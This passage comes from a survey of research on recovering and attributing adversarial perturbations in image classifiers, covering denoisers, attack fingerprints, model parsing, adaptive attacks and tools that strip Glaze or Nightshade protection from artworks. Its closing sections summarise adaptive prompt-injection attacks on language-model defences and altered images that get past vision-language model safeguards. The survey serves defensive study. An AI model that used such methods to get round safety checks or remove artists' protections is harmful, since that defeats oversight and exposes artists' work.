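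The researchers measured how often the attack was identified from the estimated perturbation and how often the reconstructed image was classified correctly, but did not report how far the estimates were from δ. The classification results suggest that an attack can be identified even when its perturbation is poorly recovered. On Tiny ImageNet, REDRL identified 99.9% of PGD attacks, but a ResNet50 labelled only 37.8% of the reconstructed images correctly, compared with 65.1% of clean ones. G probably removed enough of the attack to identify it but left enough to mislead the classifier. General damage to the images is an unlikely explanation, because G did not lower the classifier's accuracy on clean images. REDRL identified fewer DeepFool attacks (75.3%), but the classifier labelled more of those reconstructed images correctly (51.3%).

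### When the estimate beats the true perturbation

In three rows of the two tables above, the estimate gives a higher score than the true perturbation. The largest difference is for DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, at 75.3% against 64.0%. The higher scores can't come from extra information about the attack in the estimates, because the estimates are computed only from the attacked image, which both recognizers received.

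G may have encoded the attack label in the residual, but a simpler explanation is that the two recognizers classify ambiguous images differently. If a recognizer can't distinguish DeepFool from CW and labels both as DeepFool, it will be right about every DeepFool image and wrong about every CW image. The results fit this pattern. On Tiny ImageNet, the estimate gains 11 percentage points on DeepFool but loses 30 on the ℓ2 attack and 35 on the ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, it gains 2.5 points on the ℓ∞ attack and loses about 2.5 each on DeepFool and the ℓ2 attack.

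Souri and colleagues also retrained REDRL without some of its losses, but kept the recognition loss in every version. The table gives the results for Tiny ImageNet.

| Other losses | DeepFool | CW, ℓ2 | CW, ℓ∞ | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 87.1% | 58.7% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Pixel and feature | 93.8% | 60.2% | 43.0% | 82.7% |
| Pixel and classification | 71.9% | 61.5% | 53.8% | 83.7% |
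| All three | 75.3% | 66.3% | 57.7% | 85.5% |

In the versions without the classification loss, recognition of DeepFool rises to as much as 93.8%, almost 30 points above the result with the true perturbation. The CW attacks are recognized less accurately in these versions, so a bias towards predicting "DeepFool" remains the simpler explanation. Label information carried in the residual could also contribute, since these versions constrain the residual less.

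Overall accuracy rises with each added loss that pulls G's output towards the clean image, from 90.6% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10. This is modest evidence that better reconstruction helps recognition. A stronger test would train G only to recover the clean image, freeze it, and then train a recognizer on its residuals, so that training the recognizer could not influence G's output. *Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the paper, describes reconstruction and recognition as two successive steps. But the 2021 experiments trained the two networks together, so the residuals were never independent of the recognizer.

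REDRL receives only the attacked image and is larger than the ResNet18 that reached 57.5% on its own, so some of the improvement may come from the additional network rather than from recovery. Training the whole system on the recognition loss alone would also help separate these two effects.

### Fingerprints from image compression

Nicholson and Emanuele extracted their estimates without training a network, so the estimates cannot contain labels that a network learned to encode. They compressed the attacked image as a JPEG, decompressed it, and subtracted the result from the attacked image to get what they call a fingerprint. JPEG stores small blocks of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and it rounds the fine ones most heavily. The fingerprint therefore contains the fine parts of the perturbation, along with any fine texture that the photograph lost in compression.

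The experiment used 17 classes of attack. Sixteen came from running FGSM, two versions of PGD, and Square (an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help) at four limits on perturbation size, and the other was a patch attack. All the attacks targeted one undefended ResNet50, and the photographs came from ten ImageNet categories. For each kind of input, a new ResNet50 was trained to identify the attack class.

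| Input to the recognizer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacked image | 54.84% |
| Fingerprint from compressed sensing | 55.39% |
| Fingerprint from JPEG, quality 25 | 84.49% |
| Fingerprint from JPEG, quality 75 | 85.05% |
| True perturbation | 99.4% |

Compressed sensing reconstructs an image from a random sample of its pixels by finding a combination of a few simple patterns that fits them. Subtracting this reconstruction from the attacked image gave a perturbation estimate that was no better for identifying the attack than the attacked image itself, so not every reconstruction method works for this purpose.

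The two JPEG results are nearly the same, although compression at quality 25 discards much more of the photograph, so the recognizer evidently works even with a lot of irrelevant texture in the fingerprint. Such fingerprints would be poor estimates of δ by pixel distance, but they kept enough of the attack to identify both the algorithm and its size limit in most cases. Because no recognizer influenced how JPEG works, these results are cleaner evidence that the attack's signature survives than REDRL's higher figure.

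The baseline is less certain because its accuracy on the attacked images had a standard deviation of 15.62 points across four training runs, compared with 0.83 for the quality-75 fingerprints. Some recognizers may have learned to find the perturbation in the image much better than others.

Faint attacks were the hardest to identify. Nicholson and Emanuele added four ℓ2 PGD attacks with closely spaced limits from 0.1 to 0.4, two of them below the previous minimum of 0.25. Accuracy with the quality-75 fingerprints fell from 85.05% to 72.11%, while accuracy with true perturbations fell only to 97.18%. The differences between these attacks remained in δ, but JPEG fingerprints did not preserve them well.

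The researchers also checked whether different attacks tended to produce different wrong categories. If PGD tended to cause pictures from one category to be misclassified as "airplane" and Square tended to cause them to be misclassified as "truck", a recognizer might learn the categories instead of the perturbations. They found no such difference. For example, both attacks most often caused pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, to be misclassified as the same category.

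The paper claims to be the first direct demonstration that a network can identify an attack from its perturbation, but this overlooks REDRL and the work of Goebel and colleagues, both from 2021. Its contribution is a simple baseline that any trained estimator should beat.

### When the attacked image is enough

Strong perturbations may not need to be extracted before the attack can be identified. Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, trained a ResNet101 to identify both the algorithm and the victim model from attacked ImageNet photographs, with 97.9% accuracy across 15 combinations. The FGSM and PGD attacks had limits from 10/255 to 200/255, and the largest limit lets a pixel value change by 78% of its range. Changes that large are easy to see, so they are a weak test of recovery.

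Even then, the settings were harder to identify than the algorithm. Guo and colleagues used 20 possible strengths for each attack, giving 300 combinations of algorithm, victim and strength. The network identified all three correctly for 94.2% of FGSM attacks, 63.5% of PGD attacks and 26.1% of CW attacks. FGSM's strength is easy to identify because the attack changes almost every pixel by that amount. CW's strength setting controls the desired confidence in the wrong label, which affects the pixels much less directly.

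Treating each combination of algorithm, victim model and strength as a separate class also becomes unmanageable. Five algorithms, eight victim models and 20 strengths would make 800 classes, each needing its own examples. Guo and colleagues therefore propose a network with separate outputs for the algorithm, the victim model and the strength, which it estimates as a number. The network also has a module for extracting the perturbation.

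### Inferring the design of the victim model

Yao and colleagues used perturbations to infer how the victim model works, which they call model parsing. They attacked 135 classifiers that covered every combination of four properties:

- architecture, with five options from the ResNet and VGG families
- kernel size, the width of the network's filters (3, 5 or 7 pixels)
- activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output (ReLU, tanh or ELU)
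- weight sparsity, the share of weights that the researchers had set to zero (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%)

A perturbation can reveal these properties because most attacks follow the victim model's gradient. For instance, wider filters let each unit respond to a larger neighbourhood, which could affect how the changes to nearby pixels are related. The parsing network is small, with four convolutional layers, about 150,000 parameters and a separate output for each property.

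The researchers compared all three inputs on CIFAR-10 for one architecture, ResNet9. The network had to identify the other three properties, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Attack | From the attacked image | From the estimate | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| CW | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
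| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square, ℓ∞ | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

The NES attack estimates the gradient from the model's answers to queries. Its perturbations still revealed the victim's properties fairly well, but Square's did not, probably because random search depends much less on the victim's internal design. For Square, the estimated perturbation is almost as informative as the true one, but only because the true one contains so little that the network can use. A small gap between the two therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the perturbation was recovered well.

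For CW, the estimated perturbation closes about half of the accuracy gap between the attacked image and the true perturbation, compared with 85% for FGSM. Both attacks leave a signature, since their true perturbations give nearly the same accuracy, but the denoiser preserves less of it when the attack is faint.

Identifying all four properties of a victim model together is a harder test. Yao and colleagues included all 135 victim models, so a random guess would be right 0.7% of the time.

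| Attack | All four correct, true perturbation | All four correct, estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 8/255 | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 73.1% | 46.1% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 96.9% | 45.4% |
| CW | 79.3% | 19.4% |

Sparsity was the hardest property to identify. For the ℓ∞ PGD attacks, the network identified it correctly from 80.0% of true perturbations and 63.9% of estimates. Its accuracy on each of the other properties was above 95% for true perturbations and above 84% for estimates. Removing the smallest weights from a network presumably changes its gradients less than replacing its activation function.

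Yao and colleagues trained the estimator jointly with the parser, so these estimates could also come to carry the labels. The pixel loss averages over all values, so a pattern of one brightness step would add only 0.004 to it. But the large shortfall for CW suggests that joint training did not make the victim's properties easy to identify when the signal in the image was weak.

The parser worked on unfamiliar attacks only if they resembled the attacks in its training data. A parser trained on one ℓ∞ attack transferred fairly well to other ℓ∞ attacks, as did parsers among ℓ2 attacks and between NES and a similar query-based method. Training on four different attacks improved results on every attack except Square. Accuracy fell quickly when the victim model had an architecture missing from the training data. It was also much lower for attacks on adversarially trained victims, whose gradients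 are weaker. Changing PGD's step size or number of steps mattered less, and accuracy stayed between about 89% and 96%.

### Tracing an attack to the model that produced it

Attackers who can't inspect a system often compute the attack on a model of their own and hope it also works on the target. In that case, parsing reveals the properties of the attacker's model. Yao and colleagues tested this with 27 versions of ResNet9. The parser usually identified the right source, but it often confused versions that differed only in sparsity. Attacks also transferred easily between those versions. Both results probably occur because models with similar gradients produce similar attacks.

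An operator who can infer the design of the source model could switch to a classifier with a different design, even without knowing who the attacker is. In a test with transferred PGD attacks, a classifier with the same design as the source model got every attacked image wrong. Changing the activation function raised accuracy on these images to 50.1%, and changing the kernel size and sparsity as well raised it to 66.3%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91%. An attacker who learned of the switch could compute a new attack on the new design, so the benefit may be temporary.

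### Matching a new attack to a library

One method tested with class-discriminative denoising needs no recognizer. The analyst keeps a library of known attacks, each a combination of an algorithm and a victim model, and compares a new attacked image z' with them in four steps.

1. Denoise z' to get a benign estimate, D(z'), and a perturbation estimate, z' − D(z').
2. Run each attack in the library on D(z'), which gives a set of new attacked images.
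3. Denoise these images too and calculate their perturbation estimates.
4. Choose the library attack whose estimate has the highest cosine similarity with the estimate from z'.

Using the same photograph for every attack is sensible because perturbations depend heavily on the image. Denoising the library attacks as well means comparing two estimates from the same denoiser, so some of its typical errors should do less harm.

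The ranking can also stay correct when the new estimate contains a large error. Suppose the true perturbation has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two library estimates, and denoising adds an error that is perpendicular to both and doubles the length of the new estimate. The cosines fall to 0.3 and 0.15, but the same library attack still ranks first, even though most of the new estimate's squared length is error.

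The researchers demonstrated the method with a PGD attack on AlexNet, a victim model that was not in the library. The closest match was PGD on VGG19. This is a reasonable answer, since the attack algorithm is correct and VGG19 resembles AlexNet more than the other models in the library do. Both have convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with no residual connections. But this is a single example, and the researchers give no success rate.

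Two PGD runs on the same image can produce nearly perpendicular perturbations, so the perturbation from the correct library attack might have a low cosine similarity with the new one. Running each library attack several times and keeping the best match might help, but would take more compute. A trained recognizer has an advantage because it can learn what PGD perturbations have in common without matching any particular one.

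### From the algorithm to the attacker

Some recent attribution work identifies only the general type of attack. *ReLATE+* (2025) describes a system for time series that sorts detected attacks into two groups. One contains FGSM, a form of PGD and other methods that directly follow the gradient. The other contains DeepFool and methods based on optimization or on searching for the decision boundary. The system uses the group, rather than the exact algorithm, to choose a suitable classifier.

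Researchers have made faster progress with images created entirely by a generative model. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) identified the source of an image with 98.9% accuracy among 25 classes in one test and 95.0% among 27 in another. Its network can also reject images from unknown generators and learn new ones from a few examples, which DARPA had hoped to achieve for the tools behind deceptive media. Attacked photographs are harder because the victim model affects them only through a small perturbation, whereas a generator produces every pixel of its image.

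Identifying an attack does not identify the attacker. Suppose 1,000 people could have made an attacked image, all equally likely, and 600 of them use PGD. If a perfect recognizer identifies the attack as PGD, the probability for each of those 600 rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. Identifying a setting that only five people use would raise the probability for each of them to 1 in 5. But recognizers are least reliable at identifying settings, as the results for CW and for faint PGD attacks show.

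Attackers also have a reason to copy a rare signature. Once an investigator treats an odd step size or a modified tool as the mark of a particular group, anyone who knows this can use the same settings to shift the blame. The recognizer would identify the algorithm correctly, but the investigator would blame the wrong attacker. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that the threat of attribution could deter attackers. That seems optimistic for attacks that anyone can run from public code with the default settings.

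An ordinary recognizer must also choose among the attacks it knows, so it will label a new method as one of them, perhaps with high confidence. An investigator who relies on that label could then look for users of the wrong tool.

Even an exact perturbation may fit many different attackers, and Choi and colleagues found that this problem grows with the number of input values. In simulated problems with linear models, they scored their method's estimate of the attacker's capabilities from 0 (no better than an initial guess) to 1 (perfect knowledge). The score fell from 1.00 with two input values to 0.07 with 16, even though the method had extra information about those capabilities. A small colour photograph has thousands of input values, but image classifiers aren't linear and may reveal more. For curved models, observing 5,000 attacks instead of 100 barely improved the estimate of what the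 attacker believed about the model.

Attribution can be more specific if the defender prepares for it. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes embedding a different mathematical key in each copy of a model, so that attacks computed on different copies have different signatures. After training on 5,000 attacked images, a simple classifier could often identify which copy had been used to attack a new image, especially when the perturbation was large. The operator could then find the compromised device and replace it. This works only if the attacker used one of the marked copies. If the attacker had stolen that copy, the trace would lead to the victim of the theft.

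## Attacks unlike those in training

Class-discriminative denoising was trained on pairs of clean and attacked photographs, and all the attacks used FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's method. An investigator's image may have been attacked with some other method, and the denoiser's output would not show this. The denoiser returns a benign estimate for any input, so subtracting that estimate from the input always gives a perturbation estimate, even when the attack is unfamiliar.

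Training on such pairs teaches a network what clean photographs look like, which still helps against a new attack, but some of what it learns may be specific to the training attacks. For example, if every training attack left a fine, even grain over the whole picture, a network could learn to find and remove that grain. It might not correct a new attack that slightly darkened the edge of a feather, because real feathers have dark edges too.

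The main ImageNet test used new photographs but familiar attacks, so it could not expose this weakness. Gong and colleagues also ran several tests that differed more from the training data.

### Parts of an attack

The mildest departure was to weaken a familiar attack. The researchers added only a fraction p of the perturbation to the clean image, in steps of 20% from nothing to the full attack:

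partly attacked image = x + pδ

Many weakened attacks fail. In the earlier linear example, the clean image scores +1 and the attacked one −2, so 20% of the attack gives a score of +0.4 and the label stays "ptarmigan". The denoiser was trained only on successful attacks, so failed ones differ from its training data in that respect, but they are otherwise similar. For example, 20% of an FGSM perturbation with a limit of 10/255 is the same as an FGSM perturbation with a limit of 2/255, which is well inside the training range.

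Gong and colleagues added each perturbation estimate to the clean image and compared the result with the true partly attacked image. Class-discriminative denoising best matched the true images in how often the classifier kept the right label, how often it gave the attacker's label, and how far the logits moved. At 20% of the attack, plain denoising's estimates fooled the classifier less often than the true partial perturbations did. The paper gives these results only as curves.

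It also plots the distance between the adversarial estimate and the clean image. This distance is the length of the perturbation estimate, and it doesn't measure whether the estimate has the right direction. The correct length rises in a straight line from zero to the length of the full attack. Denoised smoothing's estimates were much too long. Class-discriminative denoising was closest to the line for most of the range, but plain denoising was closer below 40%. On unattacked images, where the correct length is zero, class-discriminative denoising must therefore have estimated a longer perturbation than plain denoising did.

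### Attacked, noisy and clean images together

An operator often doesn't know which images have been attacked. To simulate this, Gong and colleagues mixed equal numbers of attacked images, clean images and images with random Gaussian noise. The classifier labelled 63.08% of the mixture correctly before denoising. Accuracy rose to 72.45% with plain denoising, 88.26% with denoised smoothing and 89.11% with class-discriminative denoising, although none of the denoisers had been trained on random noise.

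If every attack in the mixture succeeded, the classifier's original 63.08% accuracy came entirely from the two-thirds of images that weren't attacked, and it classified about 94.6% of those correctly. If denoising left that 94.6% unchanged, class-discriminative denoising restored the correct label for about 78% of the attacked images, denoised smoothing for about 76% and plain denoising for about 28%. The real percentages may differ, because denoising could have improved accuracy on the noisy images or reduced it on the clean ones.

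This is good evidence that the denoiser can be used in front of a classifier without much loss of accuracy on ordinary images. It is weaker evidence for forensic use, because accuracy doesn't show what the denoiser subtracted from unattacked images. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so its length in a 224 by 224 colour image is about 19, close to the average of 20.60 for PGD perturbations in the re-attack test. A denoiser that removed this noise would produce a "perturbation" about as long as a real one, and an investigator could mistake a grainy photograph for an attacked one.

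### Unfamiliar attacks

The next tests used attacks that the denoisers were not trained on. The table compares class-discriminative denoising with plain denoising, and repeats the results for the attacks used in training.

| Attack | Reconstruction error | Benign alignment | Adversarial alignment | Plain denoising: benign | Plain denoising: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% | 42.80% | 71.97% |
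| AutoAttack | 8.81 | 94.58% | 88.39% | 84.69% | 85.53% |
| Feature attack | 7.99 | 93.25% | 63.48% | 82.90% | 26.97% |
| Wasserstein attack | 11.66 | 97.50% | 37.50% | 92.50% | 35.00% |
| PGD on smoothed classifiers | 15.89 | 76.10% | 61.54% | 68.13% | 58.24% |

Both denoisers did better on AutoAttack than on the attacks they had trained on. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to make an attack easier to recover, so the AutoAttack images were probably easier for some other reason. The test set of familiar attacks included PGD attacks with limits of almost 40/255, and the AutoAttack perturbations may have been much smaller. Gong and colleagues do not report the average length of the AutoAttack perturbations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a new method from that of a weaker attack. A better test would change the method while holding perturbation size constant.

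AutoAttack's examples also resemble the training data. The usual implementation runs one of its two versions of PGD first, then runs the other attacks only on the images where that fails. PGD therefore probably produced most of the examples against undefended classifiers. The victim models were a larger change, since two of the four, AlexNet and an adversarially trained ResNet50, were not used in training the denoiser.

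In a feature attack, the attacker picks a second photograph from another category, such as a shower curtain, and alters the ptarmigan image until an inner layer of the classifier responds to it much as it responds to the curtain. The classifier then mislabels the image because its features resemble the curtain's. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this effective against many detectors. A detector that looks for abnormal activity inside the network may find little, because the activity resembles that of a natural image. An investigator who runs a detector first might never send such an image for recovery.

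Plain denoising scored lower on benign alignment than on adversarial alignment for familiar attacks, and the reverse for feature attacks. This could be because the attacks differ in how far they overshoot the decision boundary, since adversarial alignment is harder to achieve when an attack stops just past it. Feature attacks may often stop there because they are designed to match features rather than to directly raise the wrong label's score. A partly matched image could also land in a third category, which counts as a failure of adversarial alignment.

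Class-discriminative denoising also had its largest advantage in adversarial alignment on feature attacks, scoring 63.48%, compared with 35.84% for denoised smoothing and 26.97% for plain denoising. The prediction terms in its training seem to have preserved more of what causes the wrong label, even for an attack with a different objective.

That advantage disappeared with Wasserstein attacks, which are limited by how much brightness the attacker moves and how far. The usual limits apply to the change in each pixel or the total change. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values (0, 100, 0, 0). Changing it to (0, 95, 5, 0) moves five units of brightness by one pixel, which counts as 5 toward the limit. Changing it to (0, 95, 0, 5) moves them two pixels, which counts as 10. The ℓ2 norm of the change is about 7.1 in both cases. Under a Wasserstein limit, an attacker can make fairly large changes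 to individual pixels as long as the brightness doesn't travel far, and the changes tend to follow the shapes in the picture. A denoiser that has learned to detect faint grain could easily miss them because they resemble part of the photograph.

The denoiser restored the original label for 97.50% of these images, the highest benign alignment in any of the tests, but only 37.50% of the adversarial estimates reproduced the attacker's label. Gong and colleagues presumably meant adversarial alignment when they cited lower benign alignment as evidence that the attack is more challenging. The high benign alignment is poor evidence of recovery, since random noise alone can restore most labels after some attacks.

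All three denoisers had an adversarial alignment between 35.0% and 37.5% on these attacks. Since they trained on the same attacks with different objectives, the training data looks like the main limitation. Gong and colleagues reach a similar view and suggest adding more varied attacks to the training set, but they think real progress may require pretraining without matched pairs, followed by fine-tuning. More variety would help with the attacks researchers think to include.

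In the last of these tests, the attack was ordinary PGD with a limit of 20/255, inside the training range, but the victim was a new model, a smoothed classifier. It takes a majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of the image, so the attacker needs a perturbation that still works under noise. Both alignments were lower than for familiar attacks. At 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation with this limit has a length of at most about 30, so an error of 15.89 is at least half the length of the attack. The test probably used only 364 images, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/364. The lead over denoised smoothing in adversarial alignment would then be ten images.

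### An attacker who knows about the denoiser

None of the attacks so far took the denoiser into account. Gong and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both the classifier and the trained denoiser, and who used PGD with a limit of 20/255 to find images that the classifier would still mislabel after denoising. Benign alignment fell to 36.29% and adversarial alignment to 57.11%. The other two denoisers did slightly worse on both measures.

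The reconstruction error was 12.24, slightly below that for familiar attacks. The attacker evidently changed the direction of the denoiser's error without needing to make it larger. As the earlier linear example showed, a small error in the right direction can matter more than a much larger one in another. A low pixel error on ordinary attacks therefore gives little protection against an attacker who knows the denoiser.

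Even these results may be optimistic. Benign alignment would have been close to zero if every adaptive attack had succeeded, so the attack failed on more than a third of the images. A better attack might fail less often. The attacker in this test also targeted only the label after denoising. Gong and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to mislead the investigation, for instance by making the perturbation estimate resemble someone else's attack.

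Tests against fixed attacks overstate security because they measure a defence on a sample of past attacks chosen without reference to it. A real attacker can study the defence, try many variations and keep whichever works, so the defence's weakest point matters more than its average performance.

Researchers knew this lesson by 2020 but still found it hard to apply. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, which hardly any had done in 2017, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences and substantially reduced their reported accuracy. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones, but each needed an objective suited to its defence.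 They conclude that this kind of test can't be automated. By that standard, a single run of PGD through the denoiser is a reasonable start, but it doesn't establish how far recovery can fall.

The same problem has returned in research on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences, and argues that testing in this field had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also argues against non-adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. With one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on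 average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Unlike defence, forensic recovery often deals with past images, and an attacker could not have designed an attack around a denoiser that did not yet exist. Results for fixed attacks are then a fair guide, provided the attacks are similar to those tested. The results become less reliable for attacks made after the denoiser is public, as Gong and colleagues' code is.

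### Protective changes to artworks

Some people perturb their own pictures to protect them. Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that make faint changes to an artwork before the artist posts it online, to disrupt image generators that later train on it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains how they differ. Glaze shifts the features that represent an artist's style towards another style, so that a generator learns the wrong one. Nightshade shifts the features of a picture of one thing, such as a dog, towards those of another, such as a cat, which corrupts what the generator learns about the word "dog". A third tool, Mist, interferes with the denoising process by which diffusion models learn. The protected image can still be written as x' = x + δ, but the model that the perturbation targets may not exist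 yet.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) showed that someone who wants to train on such pictures can estimate δ and remove it. The protection tools are public, so they could run the tools on ordinary images to make as many matched pairs as they liked. They used the pairs to train an autoencoder that suppresses a picture's content and outputs only the perturbation. The method then measures the entropy of this output, which is zero for a blank map and rises as the values become more varied. If the entropy is above a threshold, the method treats the picture as protected and subtracts the estimated perturbation.

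The method detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. A single model could also detect protections applied by several different tools. Recovering a perturbation is harder than detecting one, but Martin and colleagues report that the reconstructions are also accurate. They attribute this accuracy to the regular structure of the perturbations, which follow the content of the picture and recur from image to image. In their experiments, applying one protection on top of another made the result easier to detect.

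The problem of unfamiliar attacks largely disappears when the tool is public, because anyone can run it to produce training examples. The same would apply to an investigator who knew which public program an attacker had used. A new version of the program could make the trained model out of date, but that version would also be public. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page mentions changes in version 2.1 to resist a new attack, though such updates can't protect pictures that somebody has already copied.

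Later evidence on LightShed is less favourable. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, used it to clean cat photographs protected with Mist, then trained a generator on them. In more than 85% of comparisons, people preferred images from a generator trained on unprotected photographs, and the paper concludes that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively. But the study had only 15 participants, and they saw no significant difference between the results from unprotected photographs and those from protected, uncleaned ones. LightShed's poor score may therefore come as much from damage it did to the photographs as from protection it left behind.

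Pleimling and colleagues got better results by giving general image-editing models an instruction such as "Denoise the image", without matched pairs. This worked to some degree against all six protection schemes they tried, but it doesn't recover δ. In a test on paintings protected with Mist, one model, FLUX, raised the share of generated images with Van Gogh among their three closest styles from 1.3% to 74.6%. But FLUX removed the protection by repainting the pictures, and by the paper's measure of pixel accuracy, its outputs were about twice as far from the unprotected paintings as the protected versions were.

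The researchers also tested whether protectors could adapt. They built one of the editing models into UnGANable, a tool that protects photographs of faces from manipulation, so that it could search for changes that survive editing. The changes survived in only about 17% of a sample of 17 images. The search stopped improving after four steps, so the low rate may reflect this particular attempt more than the limits of what is possible. Tramèr and colleagues' advice applies here too, since a failed adaptive attack proves little until somebody has tried a better one.

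Successful recovery in this setting harms artists who don't want companies to train on their work. According to LightShed's website, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times combined. Foerster warned in a University of Cambridge statement from June 2025 that artists who use such tools are still at risk, and the team described its work as a call for better protection. The team releases the code only on request and only for research. Publication was probably right, because artists were relying on a defence that others could break, and general editing models can now break it without special training. But the burden still falls on artists, who have to protect a picture before posting it, while anyone who copies it can wait for a better removal method.

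### Images that attack vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these and the user's question to write a reply. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives an example of a small perturbation that makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. Altered images can also weaken a model's safeguards. In tests reported in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), such images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses.

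Almost no published work seems to address recovering the perturbation from these images. The defences from 2025 and 2026 mostly clean the picture so that the model answers properly. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) rebuilds the image with a diffusion model and describes its method as the first purification method for vision-language models. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) offers a training-free method. *CoDefend* (2025) comes nearest to recovery, because it trains a denoising network to remove perturbations while the vision-language model stays fixed. It still aims to restore the picture's meaning, though, and good answers afterwards would not show that the removed part equals δ.

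Other methods do even less to recover the attacker's perturbation δ. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) protects CLIP, which matches images with text, by adding a second perturbation that pushes the encoder's output away from its current value. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) develops the same idea. Like re-attacking a classifier, this can correct the answer without revealing what the attacker did. The 2025 method also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and the paper treats adaptive attackers, who do know about it, separately.

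Existing denoisers might not transfer well, because some newer attacks look quite different from FGSM or PGD. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations that spread over both coarse and fine detail, so a filter that discards fine detail removes less of them. The attacks in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) add local features, such as a patch of an object or a change of texture, instead of faint noise over the whole image. A denoiser trained on faint noise would probably treat such a patch as part of the scene. But if an investigator could recover this kind of change, its location would be more informative than that of a PGD perturbation, which covers the whole image.

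Researchers would also need new ways to score recovery. Prediction alignment compares single labels, but a vision-language model can describe the same tank in many ways, and its answer depends on the question. They could compare the encoder's output for the adversarial estimate with its output for the attacked image, much as logit distance does for classifiers. They could also add the perturbation estimate to the clean image and check whether the model gives the attacker's answer again over a range of questions.
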